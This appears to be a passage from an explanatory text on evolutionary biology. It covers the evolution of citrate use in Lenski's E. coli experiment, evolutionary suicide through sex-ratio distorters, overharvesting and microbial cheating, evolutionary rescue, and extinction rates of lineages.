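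After about 31,000 generations, or 15 years, cells in one of the twelve populations began to use citrate. By generation 33,000 their descendants could use it well, and the population had grown several-fold. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020) report in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* that none of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability even after 70,000 generations.

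This is an unusual result. Blount, Lenski and Losos review many such experiments in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018) and find that populations with the same ancestor and environment often adapt in similar ways, especially in their overall fitness. For example, all twelve of Lenski's populations acquired mutations in the same metabolic gene, *pykF*, within 20,000 generations.

Lenski's group describes the origin of the new ability in three stages. In potentiation, mutations accumulate that make it possible for the trait to evolve. In actualisation, a further mutation produces the trait, usually in a weak form. In refinement, the trait improves.

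The actualising mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA containing *citT*, the gene for a transporter that the cell normally makes only without oxygen. One copy ended up next to a promoter (a DNA switch that turns genes on) that works when oxygen is present. The transporter brings in citrate in exchange for succinate, another useful carbon compound, so the first citrate users gained little. The main refining mutation switched on *dctA*, the gene for a second transporter, which brings the succinate back so that the cell can exchange it for more citrate.

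The first evidence for potentiation came from replays, in which researchers thawed clones from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. No clone from before generation 20,000 produced citrate users, but some later clones did. Citrate use rarely evolved even from these later clones, so researchers could not tell from the replays which earlier mutations mattered.

### A mutation favoured for another reason

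Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, traced one of these mutations. It changed *gltA*, the gene for the enzyme citrate synthase, and was present in the population by generation 25,000. The enzyme makes citrate inside the cell as part of ordinary metabolism and does not take it up from outside. The mutation stopped one of the cell's own products from inhibiting the enzyme.

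The *gltA* mutation probably helped the bacteria use acetate, a waste product that they release while growing on glucose and consume once the glucose is gone. Quandt and colleagues took two clones from generation 25,000 and restored the old version of *gltA* in each. In the usual medium, the mutation increased fitness by about 3.5% in one clone and had no detectable effect in the other. When they added acetate, the mutation was beneficial in both.

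They then tested what the *gltA* mutation did for the first citrate users by comparing an early one, from generation 31,500, with a version that had lost the *citT* duplication. The duplication was neutral or slightly beneficial with the new *gltA*, but very harmful with the old one because the cells took much longer to start growing after each transfer. A citrate user without the *gltA* mutation would almost certainly have died out before any refinement could occur.

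Once the bacteria could use citrate well, the same *gltA* mutation became harmful. Several lines then acquired second mutations in the gene, and those that Quandt and colleagues tested reduced the activity of the enzyme it encodes, citrate synthase. Selection first raised this activity and later lowered it below its original level.

### A good step that was not good enough

Leon and colleagues tested whether switching on *citT* was always harmful until the right mutations had accumulated. They inserted an active copy of the gene into the ancestor and 24 later strains from the same population, then compared each with a matching strain given a dummy insertion. They grouped together the strains closest to the line that eventually evolved citrate use.

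| Strains tested | Effect of an active *citT* on fitness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and two early strains | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| From generation 29,000 | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

So the first step towards using citrate was probably slightly beneficial on the first day of the experiment. The evidence for this benefit is not strong, since the interval reaches zero. But Leon and colleagues found no later strain in which the step was significantly more beneficial than in the ancestor.

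Citrate use did not spread early on, because other mutations were more beneficial. The model of the population's progress that Leon and colleagues used implies that a typical successful mutation raised fitness by about 5% around generation 500, 2% around generation 5,000 and 1% by generation 29,000. Early citrate users with an advantage of 1.7% would have lost to cells that had become much better at growing on glucose. Mutations that improved growth on glucose could also arise more easily, because disabling a gene was often enough.

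By generation 10,000, some of these improvements had made the first step harmful. Leon and colleagues suspect a mutation in *nadR*, which changes the supply of a molecule central to metabolism, but they did not test it directly. A cell that switched on *citT* at this point had a disadvantage of about 5%, so its descendants would usually have died out within a few dozen generations. Later mutations removed the disadvantage. Candidates include the *gltA* mutation and one in *arcB*, which also improves growth on acetate. Meanwhile, easy gains on glucose had become scarce, and by generation 29,000 an advantage of 2.4% was among the best available.

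Quandt and colleagues showed that the *gltA* mutation was necessary in a strain from generation 31,500. But the ancestor, which had the old *gltA*, could switch on *citT* without harm. So the mutation seems to have been needed largely because earlier adaptation to glucose had created a problem that it helped to solve. Leon and colleagues describe the population's path as "short-sighted".

### Success with many dead cells

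The citrate users have dominated their flask but are not well suited to their new food. Blount and colleagues stained cells at the time of their usual daily transfer and counted the dead ones. In the usual medium, 10.7% of the ancestor's cells were dead, compared with 29.6% for a citrate user from generation 33,000 and 39.9% for one from generation 50,000.

Almost 20,000 generations of selection had not reliably removed the problem, though with only one clone from each date, the data do not show that mortality was rising among citrate users generally. In another experiment, citrate users evolved for 2,500 generations without glucose. By the end, they generally grew faster on citrate, but in the one evolved clone tested for mortality, more than half the cells were dead when it grew on citrate alone.

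A bacterial population can succeed despite high mortality, because access to a large new food supply can more than make up for many deaths. The ancestral metabolism had not evolved for growth on citrate in the presence of oxygen, and the mutations that would make it work well under these conditions may be several steps away.

### Weeks instead of years

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, challenged the idea that citrate use is hard to evolve. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants in as few as 12 to 100 generations. In some flasks, citrate was the only carbon source, so only cells that could use it could grow. In others, the researchers added enough glucose or glycerol for about six doublings, but transferred the bacteria weekly instead of daily.

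The second method even worked with the ancestral strain of Lenski's experiment. Six of the twelve flasks started with it contained citrate users within nine weeks, or about 60 generations, though these grew only weakly. No strain lacking *citT* evolved the ability to use citrate. The four mutant genomes that the team sequenced had extra copies of the *citT* region, and in some of them the gene had acquired a new promoter, much as in Lenski's population. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the trait's rarity was "an artifact of the experimental conditions".

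They also wrote that no new genetic information had evolved, because the bacteria had only rearranged genes they already had. Blount and Lenski replied in a blog post, quoted in *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016), that by this standard a new book contains no new information, since its letters and words appear in other books. The journalist Ashley Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* (2016), judged the debate to be more about semantics than science. That seems right for the argument about information, but experiments can show whether citrate use depended on earlier mutations.

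Blount and Lenski did not dispute the data on that question. They pointed out that their own group had already obtained citrate users within weeks by putting suitable strains on plates where citrate was the main food. They argued that the new experiments did not change how rare the trait was under the conditions of the long-term experiment.

Leon and colleagues explain that the conditions matter so much because they determine how long the bacteria go without glucose. In the long-term experiment, this is about 16 to 18 hours a day. With weekly transfers, it is nearly ten times as long between transfers. A mutation that lets a cell use even a little citrate then gives it a great advantage over cells that can't grow at all. It hardly matters if the mutation delays growth on glucose, and mutations that improve growth on glucose offer little competition.

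In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) argue that earlier mutations were not required. They stress that the first change, extra copies of *citT*, is common and reversible. It helps cells while they starve and may hurt them while they grow, so daily transfers interrupt its spread before a permanent change can occur. They add that Lenski's strain has a defect in *dcuS*, a gene that other *E. coli* use to switch on *dctA*, so this strain needs a second mutation to use citrate fully, while K-12, a common laboratory strain, does not. They think all twelve populations would probably have evolved citrate use quickly if Lenski had started with K-12.

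Minnich and Hovde put the chance of both changes at about one in 10¹⁴ per cell, and estimate that about 10¹⁴ cells had lived by generation 33,000. Roughly one success would then be expected by chance. This only weakly supports their view, because the rates are rough and the calculation leaves out the advantages and disadvantages that Leon and colleagues measured. The prediction about K-12 is also uncertain, because it rests on flasks with weekly transfers or with citrate as the only food. But the defect in *dcuS* is a good reason not to treat the 15-year wait as typical of *E. coli*.

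### Two readings of the barrier

Minnich and Hovde attribute the barrier to the feeding schedule and the strain's missing switch. The bacteria needed two changes, and under daily transfers the first gave too little advantage to last. With longer starvation, the first change gives enough of an advantage to spread in almost any strain, and the barrier largely disappears.

In Leon and colleagues' interpretation, the barrier also depended on what the population had already evolved. The first mutation was slightly beneficial at the start, but the population took other mutations with larger benefits instead. Adaptation to glucose then made the first mutation harmful, and further adaptation, partly to acetate, made it beneficial again. The line that succeeded probably did not have to pass through a harmful intermediate, because the first mutation was beneficial by the time it occurred.

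The two readings are mostly compatible. Nobody disputes that strong selection can produce citrate users quickly, or that the ancestor can switch on *citT*. But Minnich and Hovde are probably wrong to dismiss the population's history, because the same change lowered fitness by about 5% in strains from the middle of the experiment and raised it by about 2% in later ones, in the same medium and with the same daily transfers.

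The readings also make different predictions about the other eleven populations. If the delay came only from waiting for two rare mutations, each population should have about the same chance of evolving citrate use in any given thousand generations, whereas their chances should differ if earlier adaptation matters. All eleven have mutations in *nadR*, so switching on *citT* may have become harmful in them too. Both transporter genes were still present in every population at generation 50,000, and researchers could insert an active *citT* into strains from each to see where it now increases fitness.

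## How adaptation can drive a population extinct

The bacteria that evolved to eat citrate multiplied even though many of their cells died. Other adaptations can destroy the whole population. In evolutionary suicide, selection favours a trait at every step, and the trait eventually leaves a viable population unable to sustain itself.

### A gene that produces only sons

Some genes spread by biasing inheritance, without helping the organisms that carry them. In mammals and many insects, males have one X and one Y chromosome. Half of their sperm carry the X and produce daughters, and half carry the Y and produce sons. Hamilton (1967) considered a mutant Y chromosome whose sperm always reached the egg first.

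A male with this mutation has only sons, and they all inherit it. He has no more offspring than other males, but he passes on his Y chromosome twice as often. If mating is random, the ratio of mutant to ordinary males therefore doubles every generation. Biologists call such a gene a sex-ratio distorter. The table follows a distorter that starts in one male in a population of 1,000 females and 1,000 males, where each female has two offspring, as Hamilton assumed.

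| Generation | Males with the distorter | Females | Total population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 3% | 970 | 1,970 |
| 8 | 20% | 783 | 1,766 |
| 10 | 51% | 412 | 1,246 |
| 12 | 80% | 67 | 407 |
| 14 | 94% | 1.4 | 26 |
| 15 | 97% | 0.08 | 3 |

Hamilton found that the expected number of females falls below one in the fifteenth generation. The distorter's advantage stays the same throughout. Between generations 10 and 12, the ratio of mutant to ordinary males still quadruples while the number of females falls by more than 80%. Larger families would only delay extinction. Even if each ordinary family could raise ten daughters, the population would start to shrink once more than nine males in ten carried the distorter.

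An X chromosome that makes males father only daughters spreads about a third as fast as a Y chromosome that makes them father only sons. The population grows at first, because it has more females, and collapses only when there are too few males to fertilise them. In the model in *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis*, an X that distorts the sex ratio completely causes the same growth and collapse, but a weak enough distorter does not drive the population extinct.

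### Why selection does not favour saving the species

Yudkowsky's essay *Evolving to Extinction* uses sex-ratio distorters to argue that selection has no tendency to preserve species. It also describes a hypothetical "Frodo gene", which makes its carrier die to save the whole species. Suppose 100 members of a population of 10,000 carry the gene, and ten of them die averting each disaster. Everyone else survives, with or without the gene, so carriers fall from 1% of the population to about 0.9% after the first disaster. After ten disasters no carriers are left, so the eleventh kills everyone.

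The gene could spread if the survivors were mostly the carrier's relatives. It might also last in a species made up of many isolated populations, if those without it died out and those with it took their place. But this replacement would have to happen faster than the gene disappeared within each population.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a sexual species evolves a perfect way of copying DNA. Most mutations are harmful, so perfect copying is an advantage, and its carriers can still acquire useful mutations from other members through sex. It spreads until the whole species has it and no new mutations arise. Ten thousand years later the climate changes, and the species cannot adapt. The drift barrier probably keeps real copying from becoming perfect, but the example shows how a gene can spread by removing something the species will need later.

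Yudkowsky's mouse example of a distorter that produces only sons seems to be a mistake. The well-known mouse distorter, the *t*-haplotype, is on an ordinary chromosome, not a sex chromosome, as Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019) note in *Ancient gene drives*. Mosquitoes are a better example, since biologists have found Y chromosomes of this kind in two species, *Aedes aegypti* and *Culex pipiens*.

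### Distorters in cages

Distorters have wiped out populations in the laboratory. In *Polyandry prevents extinction*, Price, Hurst and Wedell (2010) studied an X chromosome in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* that destroys sperm carrying the Y, so males that carry it have only daughters. They let females in some populations mate with several males and restricted females in 12 others to one mate each. Five of the 12 died out within 15 generations because they ran out of males, according to the University of Exeter's *Does promiscuity prevent extinction?* None of the populations with multiple mating died out.

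*A male-biased sex-distorter gene drive for the human malaria vector Anopheles gambiae* (Simoni, Hammond and colleagues, 2020) describes a distorter built to control malaria. It cuts up the X chromosome in developing sperm, so about 93% of a male's offspring are sons. It also copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all offspring inherit it. The team released it into four cages of 600 mosquitoes. Two cages started with the distorter on 25% of the relevant chromosomes, and their populations disappeared after five and six generations. The other two started with 2.5%, and their populations disappeared after nine and thirteen generations.

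This distorter biases the sex ratio and also makes females sterile if they inherit two copies. Engineers designed it, but once in the cages it spread without further additions, even as the number of eggs fell.

### What stops a distorter

Hamilton's calculation assumes that any male can mate with any female. A distorter does worse if mating happens in small groups, because it then reduces the number of females available to its own carriers.

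Suppose several mothers lay their eggs on the same piece of food, with ten offspring each. The young mate only with one another, and the mated daughters fly off to find new food. If two ordinary families share the food, each family's five sons get five mates between them. If one family has the distorter, its ten offspring are all sons, and they compete with the other family's five sons for only five females. The ten sons get about 3.3 mates between them, fewer than the five an ordinary family's sons would get, so a rare distorter declines.

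If ten families share the food, a family of ten sons gets about 8.2 mates, and the distorter spreads. The break-even point is three families. Hamilton calculated that when *n* families share the food, the best proportion of sons for a Y chromosome is (*n* − 1)/*n*. This is 50% with two families and 90% with ten, and it approaches 100% as the groups become larger. Hamilton suspected that species with such Y chromosomes usually die out quickly, even though grouping gives them some protection.

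Bull, Remien and Krone (2019), in *Gene-drive-mediated extinction is thwarted by population structure and evolution of sib mating*, modelled two kinds of structure. In one model, the species lives in separate patches. The distorter wipes out the populations it invades, and migrants from unaffected patches resettle the empty ones. But if the distorter moves between patches too easily, very few unaffected populations remain, and in a real habitat the last of them could die out by chance.

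In their other model, a gene that makes sisters mate with their brothers spreads in response to the distorter. Families with the distorter have no daughters, so a female who mates with her brother avoids it. Average reproduction crashes, then partly recovers. If inbreeding halves family size and 90% of eligible daughters mate with their brothers, reproduction returns to about 45% of its original level. The model does not track population size, so it cannot show whether a real population would survive the crash.

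Multiple mating helped the fruit flies because males with the distorter produce half as many sperm, and their sperm tend to lose when they compete with another male's. Something similar happens in wild mice. *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* reports that 11.8% of 3,126 newborns carried the *t*-haplotype, while a model in which each female mates with one male predicted 66%.

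A distorter can also stop spreading because it harms its carriers. The fruit fly distorter reaches a frequency of about 30% near the US-Mexico border, and the pattern has hardly changed in 80 years. Price, Verspoor and Wedell think this is partly because of multiple mating and partly because females with two copies have fewer than half as many offspring as other females. They say there is too little data on wild flies to judge how much population structure contributes.

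### Consumers that harvest too hard

Evolutionary suicide does not require a gene that cheats at inheritance. Parvinen and Dieckmann analyse a model in which consumers simply become better at gathering food. The food is itself a living population, such as a plant or a prey animal. With one type of consumer, the equations are

dN/dt = N × [aN/(1 + N) − d₀ − d₁N − sC]

dC/dt = C × [esN − m₀ − m₁C].

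- N is the density of the food population, and C is the density of consumers.
- s is the harvesting intensity, which is the trait that evolves. (As in the earlier formula for invasion fitness, it is not the selection coefficient.)
- aN/(1 + N) is the birth rate of the food population. It falls towards zero when the food is rare, as it would if individuals had trouble finding mates.
- d₀ and d₁N are the food population's death rates from causes other than consumers. The second rises with crowding.
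- e is the number of new consumers produced per unit of food eaten.
- m₀ is the consumers' basic death rate, and m₁C is the extra death rate from competition among them.

Parvinen and Dieckmann use a = 18, d₀ = 1, d₁ = 8, e = 0.9, m₀ = 0.1 and, in the first version, m₁ = 6. Without consumers, the food population then settles at a density of 1. If it falls below 0.125, deaths exceed births and it dies out.

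Now suppose that a mutant consumer appears with a harvesting intensity of s′. While it is rare, it has no effect on the amount of food or the number of competitors, so its invasion fitness is

r = es′N − m₀ − m₁C.

The established type has a growth rate of zero in the same conditions, so esN = m₀ + m₁C. Substituting this gives

r = eN(s′ − s).

Whenever there is any food, r is positive if the mutant harvests more than the established type and negative if it harvests less. For example, at s = 3, N is 0.67, and a mutant with s′ = 3.1 multiplies at about 6% per unit of time. The mutant gets all the extra food it gathers, while all consumers share the resulting shortage.

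Solving the equations for different values of s shows that, when harvesting is moderate, food and consumers can balance in two ways. One balance is stable, so the populations return to it after a small disturbance. The other is unstable, and a small disturbance can send the populations either to the stable balance or to extinction.

| Harvesting intensity | Food density, stable balance | Consumer density, stable balance | Food density, unstable balance |
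|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 4.28 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 5 | none | none | none |

As harvesting intensifies, the two balances move towards each other. They meet at s = 4.283, with a food density of 0.29, and beyond that neither exists. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation. Past this point, consumers eat the food faster than it can grow back, whatever the food's density. The food falls below the level from which it could recover, and the consumers starve.

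### Why the collapse is sudden

Just before the collapse, the consumers are still at about 60% of their highest density. Mathematicians have proved that evolutionary suicide always involves a sudden drop to zero like this one. If a population's size shrinks smoothly to zero as a trait changes, selection cannot push the trait past the point where the size reaches zero.

This is because a population very close to such a smooth boundary is so sparse that it barely affects the conditions its members live in. A mutant from beyond the boundary could not maintain itself even if the population were absent, or the boundary would lie further out. It therefore cannot increase in number among the few established individuals, and selection near the boundary favours traits further from it.

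The consumer model has a boundary of each kind. Consumers with a harvesting intensity, s, below about 0.11 cannot gather enough food to replace themselves, even when food is at its maximum. As s approaches this value from above, consumer density shrinks smoothly to zero, but selection pushes s upwards, away from this boundary. At the upper boundary, a greedier mutant can live on the plentiful food that the established consumers have left, but it cannot maintain that food supply itself.

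The mathematician Mats Gyllenberg distinguishes evolutionary suicide, which starts from a relatively high population density, from extinctions in which a species becomes rarer and rarer. The second kind must have a different mechanism.

Evolutionary suicide requires both a tipping point at which the population suddenly collapses and selection that pushes the population towards it. Vitale and Kisdi, in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, model animals that can avoid predators by spending less time looking for food. Predators don't hunt while they are eating a catch, so when the prey become more cautious, more predators are hunting at any given time. This raises the danger for each prey animal and can favour still more caution. Eventually the prey may have too few young to replace those that predators catch. With other parameter values, selection favours more foraging near the tipping point, and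 the population moves away from it.

The predators must also have another source of food. If they depend entirely on this prey, their numbers fall along with it, and the collapse does not occur in the basic model.

### Extinction while maximising something

Evolutionary suicide can happen even when selection consistently maximises one trait. To show this, Parvinen and Dieckmann removed the direct competition between consumers by setting m₁ to zero. A mutant's invasion fitness is then es′N − m₀, so food supply is the only feature of the environment that affects it. Types therefore have a fixed ranking and evolution maximises s, but the population still dies out.

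Without direct competition, the population dies out by a different route. Consumers become far more numerous, so even moderate harvesting puts pressure on the food supply. Up to s = 0.222, the two populations stay in a stable balance. Above that, they rise and fall in cycles. Consumers multiply, food becomes scarce, consumers die off, and the food recovers. The cycles widen as s increases, and at about s = 0.224 the food population falls below the density from which it can recover.

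Parvinen and Dieckmann say that selection does not maximise anything in the first version, because both food and crowding affect a consumer's growth. This seems too strict. The condition of Metz and colleagues concerns only whether a newcomer can grow, and in the first version it can grow exactly when s′ exceeds (m₀ + m₁C)/(eN). That single number is enough to describe the environment, so harvesting intensity again ranks all the types. The first version is therefore also a case of extinction under a fixed ranking, which strengthens Parvinen and Dieckmann's main conclusion.

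Their second example is even simpler. A population with density x in one generation has density s × x² × e^(−x) in the next, where s is the growth rate that evolves. The factor x² represents the difficulty of reproducing when mates are scarce, and e^(−x) represents crowding. Selection is not frequency-dependent here, because a type with a 5% higher s has 5% more offspring than its competitor at any density, however common either type is.

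A population with s = 19 that starts at a density of 2 rises to 10.3, then crashes to 0.069. It recovers because it is still above the minimum density it needs to do so, about 0.056. With s = 20 and the same starting density, a population rises to 10.8, then crashes to 0.047. This is below its minimum of 0.053, so it dies out over the next few generations. The outcome changes from recovery to extinction at about s = 19.63, and types with a higher s have the advantage both below and above that value.

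So whether evolution has an objective and whether that objective protects the population are separate questions. The side-blotched lizards have no fixed ranking of types, but in the example with three strategies the average male always has two offspring, and nothing pushes the population towards extinction. The last model has a clear ranking, and selection for higher-ranked types drives the population extinct. A type's rank depends on how well it does in the conditions it meets, not on whether a population made up entirely of that type could survive.

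Parvinen and Dieckmann relate this to the pessimisation principle, which the nesting birds illustrated. The most efficient consumer may create conditions in which the food it depends on cannot survive.

When food and consumers stay in balance, the population usually declines for a while before it collapses. When they fluctuate, its average size may be little help in predicting collapse, and a change in the size or timing of the swings is the warning sign to look for.

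Even simple models lead to extinction, and Parvinen and Dieckmann suggest that evolutionary suicide may be fairly common. But they also describe several things that can prevent it. Harvesting harder usually has drawbacks, such as more exposure to predators, and selection stops favouring it when the drawbacks outweigh the gains. Restraint can also spread if individuals live among relatives. Another trait can evolve in response. For example, male harassment of females could drive a population extinct, but females may evolve resistance first.

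### Bacteria that cheat

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* provides an experimental test. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority turn into tough spores that can survive until food returns, and most of the rest die. Some mutants, which biologists call cheaters, make few spores by themselves but more than their share when mixed with cooperative cells.

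In a 2003 experiment, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed cheaters with ordinary cells and put the mixtures through repeated cycles of starvation and regrowth, counting both types after each stage. The outcome depended on which cheater they used. Some cheaters persisted at high frequency without much effect on the total population, while others persisted only after a severe crash. In some mixtures the cheaters died out and the ordinary cells survived, and in others the whole population went extinct.

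An example with invented numbers shows how cheating can lead to a crash. Suppose that 1% of cells survive starvation when everyone cooperates, that survival falls in proportion to the share of cooperators, and that a cheater is twice as likely as a cooperator to become a spore. If 1% of cells cheat at first, 91% do after ten cycles of starvation and regrowth. Fewer than one cell in a thousand then survives starvation. If the survivors can multiply at most a thousandfold between starvations, the population shrinks every cycle from then on, while the cheaters' share keeps rising.

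In this experiment, selection favoured a type whose success destroyed the population. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* later reported the same pattern in repeated experiments, in which cheaters spread quickly, with large crashes and some extinctions. But the experimenters supplied the cheaters in the 2003 mixtures, so we cannot tell from those results how often cheaters arise and take over in soil. In soil, spores from one failed group may also end up among cooperators from another.

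Cheating can also lead to the opposite result. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes an experiment in which cooperators that were continually exploited by cheaters evolved a way to suppress the cheaters, probably by producing a substance that inhibits their growth.

### Bacteria that poison themselves

Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, found a population that destroys itself within a day. They grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a medium containing 1% glucose. As it fed on the sugar, the bacterium released acids that lowered the pH from 7 to about 4, a level it cannot survive. After 24 hours, the researchers found no living cells.

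To check that the acid was responsible, the researchers added a buffer, a substance that resists changes in pH. With ten times the original amount of buffer, the bacteria survived. With an intermediate amount, the outcome depended on the starting number of cells. Dense populations acidified the medium and died, while sparse ones survived. When the researchers moved a sample to fresh medium every day, the population swung between high and low densities.

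Anything that slowed growth could help. Moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt saved populations that would otherwise have died, as did reducing the sugar.

Ratzke and colleagues then screened 119 kinds of soil bacteria and tested those that changed the pH most. Five of the 21 for which they report results died with little buffer and grew with more. Those five are only about 4% of the kinds they screened.

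These experiments show ecology rather than evolution, because each culture contained one strain and died before selection could have replaced one type with another. Ratzke and colleagues speculate that the acid production evolved because a cell that uses glucose faster than its neighbours gains an advantage over them, even if the resulting acid kills the whole population. To test this, researchers could grow fast and slow acid producers together and see whether the fast ones take over before the culture dies.

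Normal *Burkholderia* bacteria avoid this fate by changing their metabolism when they become crowded, but mutants that cannot sense crowding poison themselves. Other species can help too. *Co-cultivation rescues suicidal Paenibacillus amylolyticus swarms* reports that significantly more cells of a related bacterium were alive after 72 hours when they grew alongside a second species. A strain that kills itself in a laboratory flask may therefore do much better in soil.

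### When adaptation saves a population

Evolution can also prevent extinction. In evolutionary rescue, a declining population recovers because a genetic change that allows it to grow spreads in time.

Haldane's formula gives a rough idea of the odds. Suppose a population of N individuals shrinks by a fraction d each generation. Before it disappears, about N/d individuals will have lived. If each has a chance u of carrying a new mutation that lets its descendants grow by a fraction g per generation, and each such line has a 2g chance of surviving its early generations, then

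chance of rescue = 1 − e^(−2guN/d).

If a population declines by 10% per generation, the rescued type grows by 5%, and the rescue mutation rate u is one in 100,000, rescue is almost certain for a population of a million but has only about a 1% chance for a population of a thousand. Faster declines leave less time for rescue, so a sudden collapse is particularly hard to escape. Helpful alleles already present in the population improve the odds.

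The formula assumes that the mutation that would save the population also benefits its carriers, but in the consumer model it does not. The population needs restraint to survive, yet at every food density restrained consumers have a lower growth rate than greedy ones, even when both are declining. Selection therefore keeps reducing the share of restrained mutants until the population goes extinct.

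A sex-ratio distorter is different, because selection favours mutations on other chromosomes that suppress it. In generation 10 of Hamilton's example there are twice as many males as females. Every child has one mother and one father, so a daughter has on average twice as many offspring as a son. By generation 12 she has five times as many. A gene that allows carriers of the distorter to have daughters therefore has a large advantage. Hamilton thought such suppressors might explain why so much of the Y chromosome is inactive.

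Suppressors have spread in wild populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*. Over about two decades, an X-chromosome distorter called *Paris* spread from southeast Africa to Egypt and the islands of the Indian Ocean, and populations became mostly female. Suppressors followed within a few years and restored the normal sex ratio. This resembles evolutionary rescue, but nobody has shown that the populations would have died out without the suppressors.

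### The shortage of cases in the wild

Parvinen (2005), in *Evolutionary suicide*, proposes extinction through adaptation as an alternative to the usual explanation, that a species failed to adapt to a changed environment. Few wild cases support this. The best candidate among distorters is a local population of the fly *Drosophila neotestacea* in Washington State. Simoni and colleagues cite a report that it crashed after an X-chromosome distorter left it with only females.

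To confirm a case of evolutionary suicide, biologists would have to show that a population was viable, that selection spread a harmful trait through it, and that the trait caused the extinction. They would need to have studied the population before it disappeared. By the time anyone notices that it is declining, a new disease or habitat loss may also explain the decline. Evolutionary rescue is also difficult to confirm. The population survives to be studied, but biologists have to establish that it would have died out without the genetic change, which usually requires similar populations that did not acquire it.

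## What extinct lineages do and do not show

Biologists can seldom confirm that adaptation destroyed a particular wild population. But they can use fossils and family trees of living species to compare many species that had a suspect trait with others that did not, and see which died out sooner.

About 99% of the species that ever lived are extinct, but this is weak evidence that selection lacks foresight, because almost any process would produce a similar figure given enough time. Suppose the number of living species stays constant, and each species lasts five million years on average before a new one replaces it. After 500 million years, a hundred species have died out for every one alive, so 99% are extinct. If foresight had doubled the average lifespan, the figure would still be 98%.

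The reasons species died out are more informative than how many did. Some met a shock that no planning would have helped them survive, such as the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. Others lived in an environment that changed faster than they could adapt, which shows that selection can be too slow, but an engineer with excellent foresight can also run out of time. The only extinctions that bear directly on foresight are those in which selection favoured a trait that later made the species more likely to die out. A process that gave any weight to later consequences would have rejected at least some of these traits.

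The causes of extinction overlap. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* (2021) puts the start of the dinosaurs' decline at about 76 million years ago, so the asteroid hit a group that was already declining. A trait favoured for its short-term benefit may also do no harm until conditions change, like perfect DNA copying in Yudkowsky's example.

### Whether old lineages are safer

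In *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973), the American biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that lineages that have lasted a long time are no less likely to go extinct than younger ones. If selection prepared lineages for the future, we might expect the older ones to be less likely to go extinct. Van Valen had compiled the lifespans of about 25,000 taxonomic groups, according to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life page *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. His *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (1979) restated the result that, among groups with a similar ecology, the probability of extinction stays constant, within the error of the data, however long a group has existed. The probability does differ between groups such as mammals and clams.

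If a is the constant rate of extinction, the number of an original N₀ species that survive to age t is

N = N₀e^(−at).

If species go extinct at a constant rate a, half of them are gone after a time of 0.69/a, and the survivors last another 1/a on average, whatever their age. If a is 0.2 per million years, a species that has already lasted 20 million years will last five million more on average, the same as one that has just appeared.

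Van Valen's explanation is known as the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. When one species improves, conditions get worse for its competitors, prey or predators, and their improvements make conditions worse for it. Fisher's "deterioration of the environment" included this effect. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) contrasts the hypothesis with the older hill-climbing picture, in which evolution slows to a halt near the top of the hill until the physical environment changes.

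We would expect the law if selection lacks foresight, but the law does not establish that selection lacks it. Random shocks that arrived at a steady average rate would produce the same curve. A Red Queen world in which every species planned ahead might also produce it, because the plans could cancel out, just as two chess players who improve equally win no more often against each other than before.

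A group can also seem to fit the law when its species differ greatly in their risk of extinction. Van Valen simulated groups that mixed two kinds of species with different extinction rates. When the two kinds were equally common, the mixture was hard to distinguish from a uniform group unless the rates differed by a factor of about three. A trait that doubled the risk of extinction could therefore be common in a group that seems to fit the law.

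Later work has found many cases in which extinction risk is not constant. In the oceans, older genera (groups of closely related species) tend to survive better than younger ones. In *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) asked whether genera become tougher with time or whether the fragile ones die first. Their model gives each genus a random, fixed toughness when it originates. At each of 84 boundaries between geological intervals, the model removes the weakest genera, matching the number that died out in the fossil record.

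This simple rule explained 25% of the variation in survival between genera of different ages, but it overestimated how well old genera survive. When Tikhonov and colleagues added a random element of luck at each boundary, the figure rose to 64%. Letting toughness grow or shrink with age then made almost no difference, and the best-fitting rate of change was close to zero. So there is no sign that marine genera, on average, become better at avoiding extinction as they evolve. In the fitted model, about 57% of extinctions struck genera that were tough enough to survive the event but had bad luck. Luck here includes anything that fixed toughness leaves out, such as a trait that helps in one crisis and harms in the next.

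Other groups show the opposite pattern, at least during crises. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* (2022) found no clear effect of age on extinction in stable periods, but a strong one during the mass extinction about 252 million years ago, when older insect lineages were more likely to disappear. These lineages may have been too closely adapted to the conditions before the crisis. The dinosaur study reports the same contrast between the last ten million years before the asteroid impact and earlier periods.

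Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, considers it unclear whether young species generally die out faster than older ones, and points out that the Red Queen hypothesis could hold even if they do. For example, young species often live in a small area, which makes them vulnerable whatever their competitors do. Because age has such varied effects, looking at particular traits is more useful.

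### Crustaceans with large sperm pumps

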